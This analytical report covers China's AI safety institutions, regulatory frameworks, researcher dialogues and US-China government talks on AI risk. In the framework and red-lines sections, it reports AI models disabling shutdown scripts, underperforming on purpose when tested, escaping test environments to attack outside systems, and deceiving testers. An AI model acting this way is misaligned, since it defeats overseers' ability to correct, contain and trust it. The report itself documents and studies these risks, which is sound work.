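It is also unclear which ministry backs CnAISDA. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, wrote that it had government support but did not say whose. Singer and his co-authors think it may be the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner. That would fit Sheehan's report, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, that the leadership quietly put the commission in charge of coordinating AI policy across ministries after ChatGPT appeared.

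China had several reasons to prefer a network to a single institute. During 2024, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutions that might have become the national institute, and some websites already claimed to represent it. That June, Zeng Yi announced his own "Chinese AI Safety Network". A network that included most of these groups allowed the government to avoid choosing between them, and to avoid creating an agency that might hinder Chinese developers. Canada, France and India had also divided the work among existing organisations.

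China also needed an organization to send to international meetings. Its lack of an institute had at least partly kept it out of technical work among other countries' institutes, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*. CnAISDA's main function is therefore to represent China abroad. Unlike CAISI in the United States, it does not test models itself, although several of its members do. Its name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

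The founders addressed extreme risks in a six-point initiative that they circulated at the launch and that Singer and colleagues reprint. They asked for early warnings about any AI system that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human survival, and they wanted governments to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading.

CnAISDA had a chance to meet foreign counterparts at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi launched in 2026, would replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety abroad. Singer and colleagues expected CnAISDA's real effect to come through its members, who gained standing from the association's launch. The members' work is easier to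 find than the association's.

### The regulator's framework

The most official Chinese text on AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes cybersecurity standards, has published an edition of it every September since 2024. The committee works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator.

TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre released Version 2.0 in September 2025. Its acknowledgments include leading research laboratories and the technical organisations closest to government, according to Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. They think the project shows how the Party-state forms its view of a new technology before it acts.

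Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a commentary for the regulator's website explaining the framework. He described a "major leap" from preventing risks in general to keeping AI under human control. China Daily (2025) reports that he counted the long-term survival of humanity among the things the framework should protect. This is unusually direct evidence of engagement, because a named researcher wrote for a named agency about loss of control.

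| Edition | Main focus | On loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Flaws in AI systems and dangers in their use | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power |
| 2.0, September 2025 | Also effects on jobs and ethics | Such behaviour might follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Agents and robots | Recursive self-improvement; models that refuse to shut down or deceive their testers |

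TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) moved from speculation to reported events. Its preface says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that performed worse on purpose once they detected a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. The last case is almost certainly OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face two months earlier, though the preface does not name it.

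The framework calls for research into shared principles for handling catastrophic risks and repeats Xi's phrase about keeping AI always under human control, but it also makes innovation in AI the first priority. Its list of risks built into the technology includes foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips and software, which most researchers wouldn't call a safety issue. The Korean news site OhmyNews points out that the framework also lists information that threatens the state's ideological security. An official can therefore cite the framework in support of work on runaway agents, censorship or Chinese-made chips.

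Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called the TC260 text guidance rather than mandatory law. But he expects regulators to measure companies against it, and thinks customers will trust firms that follow it. Chinese companies usually have good reason to care what the regulator thinks, so a voluntary text from TC260 probably has more influence than one from an American standards agency.

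Testing has lagged behind the writing. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the cyberspace regulator, said in September 2026 that China urgently needed regular professional tests for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and the strength of models' safeguards (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). In the same article, an official researcher, Li Yangchun, described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. The design is sensible, but neither man mentioned a test for loss of control.

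### Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, together wrote a more technical document, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. They published it in 2025 and released a second version in July 2026. It is closer to the safety policies of American AI companies than to a government plan.

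A developer who follows the framework first asks where people will use a model, who or what might cause harm with it, and what it can do. The developer then compares the answers with red lines, which mark outcomes nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which give early warning that a model is getting close to a red line. A model below both is in the green zone, and the developer can release it with ordinary precautions. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and special authorisation. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should restrict its release or even its development. The second version has red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control.

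Shanghai AI Lab has applied the method to recent frontier models. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses them in seven areas. Four bear directly on loss of control: AI research without human supervision, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The other three are cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and persuasion.

No model crossed a red line, and all stayed in the green zone for cyberattacks and unsupervised AI research. Most were also green for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were in the yellow zone for both.

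These results are less reassuring than they sound, because the laboratory helped to set the lines and then decided which side each model fell on. They also date from July 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. The February 2026 edition narrowed the work to five areas and made the cyberattack scenarios harder. The laboratory's researchers also studied "mis-evolution", their term for an agent's behaviour going wrong as it adds to its own memory and tools without supervision, and tested ways to reduce the risks. On paper, this work is closer to safety researchers' concerns than CAISI's stated mission is.

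The framework binds no one. The laboratory can publish a worrying result, but nothing in the framework lets it stop another company's release.

Many of the original framework's safeguards work only if the developer can check who is using a model, filter requests and withdraw the model. Developers can't do this once people have downloaded the weights. In November 2026 Concordia and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, therefore published a companion for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It recommends that developers judge a model by the most dangerous version a well-funded group could make from it, and set the limits lower than for a closed model.

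They acknowledge that the available defences are weak and suggest opening access to yellow-zone models in stages. Developers can train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers have restored it by retraining models on as few as ten unrelated examples. Removing the dangerous material before training holds up much better, though a user can still give it to the model later.

In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.AI delayed the open release of GLM-5.3, citing the risk that people might misuse the model. It let selected security partners examine the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from a document that Z.AI's own staff helped to write, and it gives no test results.

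The companion leaves out loss of control because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does. They promise to add the topic if such evidence appears. The omission is debatable, because they stress throughout that nobody can recall an open model, and that should matter as much for a model that resists shutdown as for one that helps a criminal. They have a point, however, that the evidence so far is mostly about misuse.

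### What the companies have promised

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed safety commitments from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. According to CSET's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, a group of institutions led by the National Development and Reform Commission founded the alliance in 2017. The industry ministry guides it.

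Singer and colleagues describe the pledge as a domestic version of the one that AI developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks with concrete thresholds, and to act when a model reached them. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. Singer and colleagues do not report what the Chinese pledge says about loss of control. They welcome the pledge as a sign that foreign ideas can gain acceptance in China when they suit its interests.

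Such a pledge is not legally binding, and by late 2025 there was little sign that the companies had published what the Seoul signatories promised. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists a safety framework for each of the five Western companies it compares, but none for the three Chinese ones, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none from mainland China.

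Chinese companies may have unpublished internal rules. Z.AI also partly kept its Seoul promise by working with Concordia in 2026 on a document about open-weight models. But the document makes recommendations for all developers of such models and does not commit Z.AI to stop at any particular point. Outsiders can at least hold Anthropic or OpenAI to a published text, even if the company later rewrites it.

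### How much research there is, and how independent

Singer and colleagues report that Chinese technical research on AI safety had grown noticeably by 2023. Some of it dealt explicitly with catastrophic risks. Chinese scientists wrote broad surveys of alignment methods and built SALAD-Bench, a test that covers chemical, biological and nuclear threats as well as cyberattacks and manipulation.

The number of institutions named on a paper can overstate how many separate groups do this work. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of frontier-risk tests, lists five institutions but is largely the work of one team. Of its 21 authors, 20 belong to the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng directs, and most of them also belong to a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Another of the five institutions is the Beijing Key Laboratory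 of Safe AI and Superalignment. "Superalignment" is researchers' word for keeping AI much more intelligent than people in line with human aims, so at least this group has superintelligence in the strict sense in mind.

Some philosophers also work on superintelligence. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, a team at Fudan University released a report on risk and ethics in the age of artificial superintelligence, according to the university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026). One of the report's expert advisers came from the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state body that helps write TC260's guidance. The connection is weak, but it means that someone at an institute that helps draft rules has read about superintelligence.

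Concordia AI is an important English-language source on all this, but it is also a participant. It writes frameworks with laboratories and companies and hosts workshops at the conference it reports on. Its accounts of who attended and what they said are probably reliable, but it has an interest in showing that the field is growing. Its *Special Edition* on the 2025 conference reports that Zheng Nanning warned there, three months after his lecture to the Politburo, that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control. This makes it more likely that he told the Politburo the same thing, but doesn't prove it.

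Singer and colleagues are more skeptical. They believe that Beijing backed CnAISDA mainly to have a place in international discussions, and that the people most worried about catastrophe remain a minority in Chinese AI policy. They also found the quality of some Chinese safety evaluations unclear. Several of the institutions that test whether AI models help with dangerous chemicals also test for answers that would harm China's image, and the law has so far put more weight on protecting China's image. CnAISDA was also launched more than a year after the British and American institutes.

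The sceptics are mostly right about what companies must do. Their case that officials don't listen to safety researchers is weaker, because the regulator's committee now describes in some detail the behaviours those researchers have reported.

### Rules for agents in 2026

Researchers' concerns about AI agents have come closest to becoming binding rules. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers must get better at detecting and blocking an agent's misbehaviour, intervening when it happens and recovering afterwards. They should also tell users what an agent decides by itself and leave the final decision to the user. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters article in The Standard, describes the policy and reports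 that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia, believes it would be the first in the world.

The word "operational" narrows the idea considerably. An agent that deletes the wrong files is out of control in this sense, though its owner can usually switch it off. The officials responsible also have worse cases in mind. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, called for particular vigilance against frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

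In August researchers reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got round the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The Standard received no comment from Moonshot and does not mention any response from Chinese regulators.

The public does not yet know who is writing the agent standard. Earlier texts suggest a mixture of state institutes, companies and a few academics. Six of the 22 organisations that drafted a TC260 guide to the secure use of AI, published for comment in January 2026, are technology companies, including Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. The drafters also include two banks and a body associated with Shanghai's AI research. In 2025 a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security wrote a white paper on agent security with China Telecom, Huawei, Tsinghua and others, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's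 *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025). Safety researchers could take part through the universities and laboratories, but they would have to argue their case alongside the companies whose products the standard will cover.

A general AI law is further off. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research on broader legislation, according to a longer version of the Reuters article in The Straits Times. The newspaper does not report him giving a date for it.

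The Chinese government can hold back products. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the cyberspace regulator finished its rules, which were mostly about content. They released many of the chatbots once the rules took effect that August.

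## Meetings and joint statements by researchers of both countries

Some of the Chinese scientists who advise their government also meet regularly with Western AI safety researchers. Their main forum is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which has produced five joint statements since 2023. In several, the signatories asked for controls much stricter than any Washington or Beijing has adopted. Former diplomats and military officers from the two countries hold separate talks. They usually know less about AI than the scientists, but more about how governments make decisions.

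### Who runs IDAIS and who attends

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Their partners were the Ditchley Foundation, Russell's research centre at Berkeley and FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The Safe AI Forum, which began as a FAR.AI project, now organises the meetings. It had become an independent non-profit by May 2025, according to FAR.AI's *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

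The forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, its own account of the meetings. The Packard Foundation, an American charity, gave $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, according to its grant record, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. It is unclear what the Chinese hosts contribute. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped host the two meetings in China, both have state backing, so they are unlikely to have invited Geoffrey Hinton to discuss human extinction if the authorities had objected.

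| Meeting | Partners | Main proposals | Policymakers reported to have taken part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Ditchley Foundation, Russell's centre, FAR.AI | Registration of powerful models; emergency shutdown | None reported |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Five red lines | Senior Chinese officials, unnamed |
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Emergency plans, proof of safety, verification | Policymakers and former Irish president Mary Robinson |
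| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Action against deceptive AI; red lines that outsiders can verify | Senior Chinese officials, unnamed |
| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | None reported |

Chinese participation has grown. Four of the 19 people who signed at Ditchley worked in China. In Shanghai, 15 of 32 did, judging by the list in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, which survives on a copy of the dialogues' website. People from companies have also signed. The head of Zhipu, now Z.AI, and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed in Venice and Shanghai.

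### The red lines

At Ditchley the scientists recommended that governments set "clear red lines" and immediately shut down any AI system that crossed one, including every copy. They did not say where the lines should be. In Beijing five months later they proposed five, published in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They wanted to rule out AI systems that:

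- copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help, which includes building new systems as capable as themselves;
- take actions that unduly increase their own power and influence;
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons;
- can by themselves carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm;
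- can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross any of the other lines.

For self-copying, cyberattacks and deception, the scientists objected to the ability itself as well as to its use. This matters because testers can measure an ability before anyone gets hurt. But regulators would still have to decide what words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" mean. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without being instructed to. Whether the models behind those agents crossed the fourth line depends on how much damage such models could do, which OpenAI and its critics would probably disagree about.

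A government that accepted the Beijing proposals would have to make developers register models and training runs above a set level of computing power or ability. It would need legal power to stop the distribution and use of a dangerous model. Its regulator would adopt requirements that matched those of other countries, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a red line. International auditors would assess the country's rules, and if the rules failed the audit, its companies would lose access to foreign markets. The scientists also asked governments and AI developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

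China would find some of this easier than the United States, because it already requires certain AI services to pass a security assessment, while American testing still depends on voluntary agreements. Both governments would find it hard to let foreigners audit their regulators. The shutdown rule from Ditchley would also conflict with Beijing's support for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

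### Safety cases and verification

In Venice the scientists asked each country to set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and called for an international body to bring these authorities together. The authorities would agree on how to report incidents, what to do in an emergency, and which "tripwires" should trigger action.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also proposes requiring more of developers as their models become more capable. Experts would set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to a red line. Limited testing would be enough for models below these thresholds, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince scientists that the system is safe. Engineers in other dangerous industries do this routinely. The state could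 also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the company trained the model further or released it. Monitoring would continue after release, with automatic checks that shut a model down if someone used it in conditions its safety case did not cover.

This rule would be hard to satisfy. In the same statement, the scientists admitted that tests give only a rough understanding of a model and that the science needed to control very advanced AI does not yet exist. A government that applied the rule strictly might have to stop the most capable models until the science had advanced enough to meet it.

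If the United States and China both promised not to train models above a certain size without an approved safety case, each would want to check that the other was keeping its word, but neither would want to hand over its companies' secrets. The scientists suggested independent audits, software that logs what developers have done, and mechanisms built into AI chips, which might, for example, record whether a chip had been used in a very large training run. The scientists described such checks between states as something for the future and asked governments and charities to pay for the research through new global funds. They hoped that trusted methods would make agreements possible between countries that do not trust each other, as such methods had in other fields.

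In Shanghai the scientists added that action was urgent because some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their makers' controls. A safety case based on test results is much weaker if a model can recognise a test and behave well until it is over. The scientists therefore asked for monitoring before and after release, and for research into systems that are safe by design. They also proposed an international body to help set and verify red lines.

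The London meeting dealt with a different danger, AI-enabled cyberattacks. The scientists met at the Royal Society on 17–19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They warned that within a year, people with little technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can manage today. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that they mentioned loss of control as one of the broader challenges ahead. They may have chosen the subject for tactical reasons. Concordia AI reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted government talks to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, so the declaration covered what officials were already willing to discuss, though this also gave them less reason to discuss superintelligence.

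### Who in government has read the statements

On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), but officials can express enthusiasm to famous guests without committing to anything. The scientists met senior officials again in Shanghai the following year. The organisers have not published the officials' names or ministries, so outsiders cannot tell whether those officials could change policy.

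Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed the Shanghai warning about AI that deceives its makers, work close to the Chinese government. Both are at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. They also hold posts in the industry alliance that collected safety commitments from Chinese companies, so they help set expectations for those companies. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) also lists Hu, along with staff of Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

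The accounts of the five meetings name no serving American official. Ed Felten, a White House technology adviser under President Obama, signed the Ditchley statement, and Dan Baer, a former US diplomat, signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. Outside the dialogues, Bengio and Russell testified to the Senate in 2023, and Hinton and Max Tegmark, who have also signed IDAIS statements, briefed senators in September 2026. There is no record that any of them discussed the red lines on those occasions.

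Zhang Ya-Qin, who co-founded the dialogues, has made the strongest claim for their influence. He said many governments, "including China", had used the dialogues' statements as a reference in writing policy, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). He does not name a policy in the passage FAR.AI quotes.

Some Chinese texts resemble the statements. Six months after the Beijing meeting, the cyberspace regulator's standards committee warned in the first edition of its safety framework that future AI might copy itself and seek power. The first two red lines cover the same dangers. But researchers had been writing about both for years, so the committee could have found them elsewhere. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (July 2024) opens in more general terms, with "safety, reliability,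 controllability and fairness".

The closest match is in the non-binding risk framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in 2025. Its yellow lines work the same way as the Venice thresholds. Two of the laboratory's researchers, Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao, had signed the Venice statement ten months earlier. The idea probably came at least partly from these discussions, although American companies already used similar thresholds and the Venice signatories said they were building on those.

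### Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) reports that they had held 11 rounds by January 2025, in third countries or online. The Minderoo Foundation, set up by the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, funds the dialogue.

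Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official under President Biden, led the American side. The dialogue began after Brookings approached Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who chaired the Tsinghua centre at the time. The founders worried about an arms race in which each country builds up military AI because it sees the other doing so. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks at Brookings, noted that the rules on nuclear weapons had begun between two superpowers and then spread, and hoped for something similar with AI.

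The experts have discussed how weapons identify targets, whether AI can comply with the laws of war, what data the military trains it on and how to make it safe. They also found that they used the same words differently, so a joint group compiled a glossary, which they published in August 2024. Dong Ting of the Tsinghua centre, who joined that group in 2023, recalled that everyone wanted to manage the risks of AI but no one could say exactly what they were. Some of the risks people mentioned were familiar cybersecurity problems that AI made worse. In *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, Hass and Kahl describe the aim as finding out how each side decides to use AI in national security and whether the two could agree on limits.

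A military commander who trusts a faulty system can start a war without any superintelligence, so the subject is important in its own right, but it overlaps only partly with what the scientists discuss at IDAIS. According to an article in China-US Focus, most participants in unofficial AI talks come from foreign policy and the military, and too few know the technology. Fu, who has signed three IDAIS statements, is one of the few people who take part in both sets of discussions.

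R. David Edelman, a former US official now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked back on seven years of the dialogue in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He said it rests on mutual interest, since the two governments do not trust each other. In his view, officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies, so they rely on outsiders to explore ideas, which they can use or deny having supported. He thought such talks might produce better ideas than official ones, but could not claim more access.

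Edelman found it significant that people in Beijing now say the technology is moving faster than their government can follow. He and Ryan Hass, who also takes part in the dialogue, saw the most room for agreement on the risk that criminals or terrorists might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Neither mentioned loss of control or superintelligence. Hass said progress had been "very jagged", with sudden advances after some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing.

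Security specialists sometimes discuss loss of control over AI. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, a member of a visiting group describes presenting the subject at forums in Shanghai and Beijing and in private meetings around them. The institute wants to notice a loss of control before it becomes a crisis by listing warning signs in advance and watching for them, as intelligence agencies do.

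### The claim about nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Three people connected with unofficial talks have partly credited those talks for the agreement. Kahl said at the Brookings event that the experts had found both sides shared this aim, and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest traced the agreement to the glossary, which came out three months earlier. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who has taken part in talks on military AI, said the agreement was "only possible" because of years of quiet discussion, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026).

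All three had a stake in the talks' success. Their evidence is mainly the order of events, since none of them described an official taking the idea from the dialogue into the negotiations. The Pentagon had already committed the United States to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the talks are unlikely to have changed the American position. They may have shown American officials that Beijing would accept the same rule in a joint text, which was the harder part. No one has shown that the talks were necessary, as Shanahan's "only possible" implies.

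Sarah Beran, who was the senior China official on the National Security Council in 2022, gives better evidence that unofficial meetings can work. China cut off military talks that year after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Beran told NPR that her side used unofficial meetings to float ideas about how to restart the talks, and then negotiated through formal channels. Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks in 2023. Beran also has an interest, because when she gave this account she was about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs such dialogues. But she is describing her own work in government. In her account, officials had already decided what they wanted and used the experts to test it.

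*Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue helped prepare the official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Hass, who took part in the dialogue, called those talks "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations. The experts may have helped persuade the governments to meet, but evidently could not get them to agree on an agenda.

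### The Statement on Superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, directly addresses the subject that most of these talks avoid. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, in the strict sense of the term, until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it.

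Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Yao and Zhang. The American signatories held an unusually wide range of political views for a joint statement. They included Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser; Steve Bannon, chief strategist in Trump's first White House; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. All three were out of office. The demand is short and leaves out who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus, and how anyone would enforce the ban in another country.

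Yao and Zhang, the two Chinese signatories, hold senior posts at Tsinghua, a state university. They called for a halt to the development of superintelligence, which many companies openly want to build. Six months later, both were in London for IDAIS, and Tsinghua publicised the visit. The Chinese government evidently tolerates this position, at least from scientists of their rank, though it doesn't necessarily agree with it.

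### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which summarises the evidence on general-purpose AI and does not recommend particular policies. A government can therefore support it without promising to do anything. According to IISD, a research institute that follows international negotiations, the 2026 edition sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society. It lists loss of control as a malfunction.

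China nominated an expert to the panel that commented on the drafts of this edition, and the United States did not. The Biden administration had supported the first full edition, published in January 2025, but the Trump administration declined to back its successor. American experts still contributed, and Bengio and colleagues thank the think tanks RAND and the Carnegie Endowment, among others, for reviewing the report. The US government mainly lost a formal opportunity to question and correct the drafts before publication. As a result, the United States had no official role in the best-known scientific review of AI risk, although the leading AI companies are American and China did have a role.

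### Talks without a mandate

Unofficial talks can continue when governments stop speaking. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has continued since Trump's first term, through a pandemic and two changes of administration. People who have met for years can notice when the other side changes its mind. Shanahan has recently heard Chinese participants admit that their country is behind in some areas and still say that the two sides must talk. Other groups also meet regularly. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations held the eighth round of its talks on the digital economy in October 2025, and former officials and experts from both countries issued the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

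Participants can also be more candid. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, attended several AI discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She told NPR that people there could raise sensitive issues because they did not have to reach a public consensus. She described a sense of "shared vulnerability" in the meetings.

Scientists can offer technical help that diplomats cannot. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested in October 2026 that experts from the two countries compare ways of testing for loss of control. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he also wanted them to discuss models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build test environments that such models cannot escape. These discussions could make both countries' laboratories safer without either government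 agreeing to any limits.

These advantages depend on the participants having no mandate, which is also the main weakness. Scientists can sign a statement asking for audits of their countries' regulators, but they have no authority to let the auditors in. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who takes part in similar talks on economics, said such talks can gain time and lay groundwork but need some support from both governments. Some participants told NPR that the Trump administration gives them less attention than earlier administrations did. If so, even good ideas from the talks are less likely to influence US policy.

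The dialogues also rely on the same few people. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang have signed all five IDAIS statements. Participants can speak more frankly because they have known each other for a long time, but people who already agree that AI could end human life are unlikely to discover why a sceptical official disagrees. Relying on so few people also makes the talks fragile, because most of the leading scientists are well into their careers and a younger researcher cannot easily get the same hearing from a minister.

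Many Chinese participants work for state universities or institutes, and they have to consider what their superiors will think of what they say, especially to Americans. When a Chinese expert expresses concern about AI, it may be a personal opinion, a message from a ministry, or something in between. American participants have interests too. Bowman works for Anthropic, and Dan Hendrycks, another Shanghai signatory, advises xAI. But the Americans can publicly contradict their own government at much less risk than the Chinese participants can.

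A Chinese signature can be more telling because people who need permission seldom sign things their superiors strongly oppose. Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, according to Concordia AI, and a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for the official talks to resume. They may have been helping to prepare for a decision that their government had already begun to consider. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Chinese experts can do much more once their leaders openly approve. He said it matters to have "that kind of green light from the top", even if the official talks achieve little at first.

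## Talks between the two governments, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the meeting produced no results. Trump and Xi revived the idea of AI talks in 2026 and assigned them to trade officials. By the end of September, the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Published accounts of these meetings name no AI safety researchers, although officials now say they want to discuss dangers that include AI agents nobody can control.

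### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their officials took six months to arrange the first meeting, which was held on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Cyberspace Administration and the Party's foreign affairs office.

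Those bodies write most of China's AI rules, so the delegation could have discussed safety in some detail. But Yang specialised in relations with the United States, which suggests Beijing saw the meeting mainly as diplomacy.

The two governments published separate accounts instead of a joint statement. The White House said its delegation had stressed that AI must be safe and trustworthy, and had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side said it had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued for the United Nations as the main forum for AI governance. American officials had announced beforehand that they would not negotiate over the restrictions, so the talks could not resolve China's main complaint.

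Neither government has fully explained why no second round followed. Ryan Hass of Brookings blamed the first round's failure on mismatched expectations, and these probably made another round less attractive. The governments also ran out of time, because the United States held a presidential election that November and in January 2025 Trump replaced the officials who had prepared the Geneva talks.

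Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment in nearly the same words. It covers only the decision itself, not AI that interprets radar signals or recommends a response, so a president could keep full control of the decision and still act on a false alarm from an AI system. Neither government can check whether the other is complying.

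### A dialogue without a date

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, on the first visit to China by a US president since 2017, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The following week Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said the two countries' leaders had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence". TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, which quotes him, reports that few details were available on what the dialogue would cover.

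Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent talked that month about a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Sun Chenghao, of the Tsinghua centre that holds unofficial talks with Brookings, thought the governments might compare ways of managing AI's effects on society, such as its effect on youth employment. Neither man mentioned AI escaping human control in the remarks TAG24 quoted.

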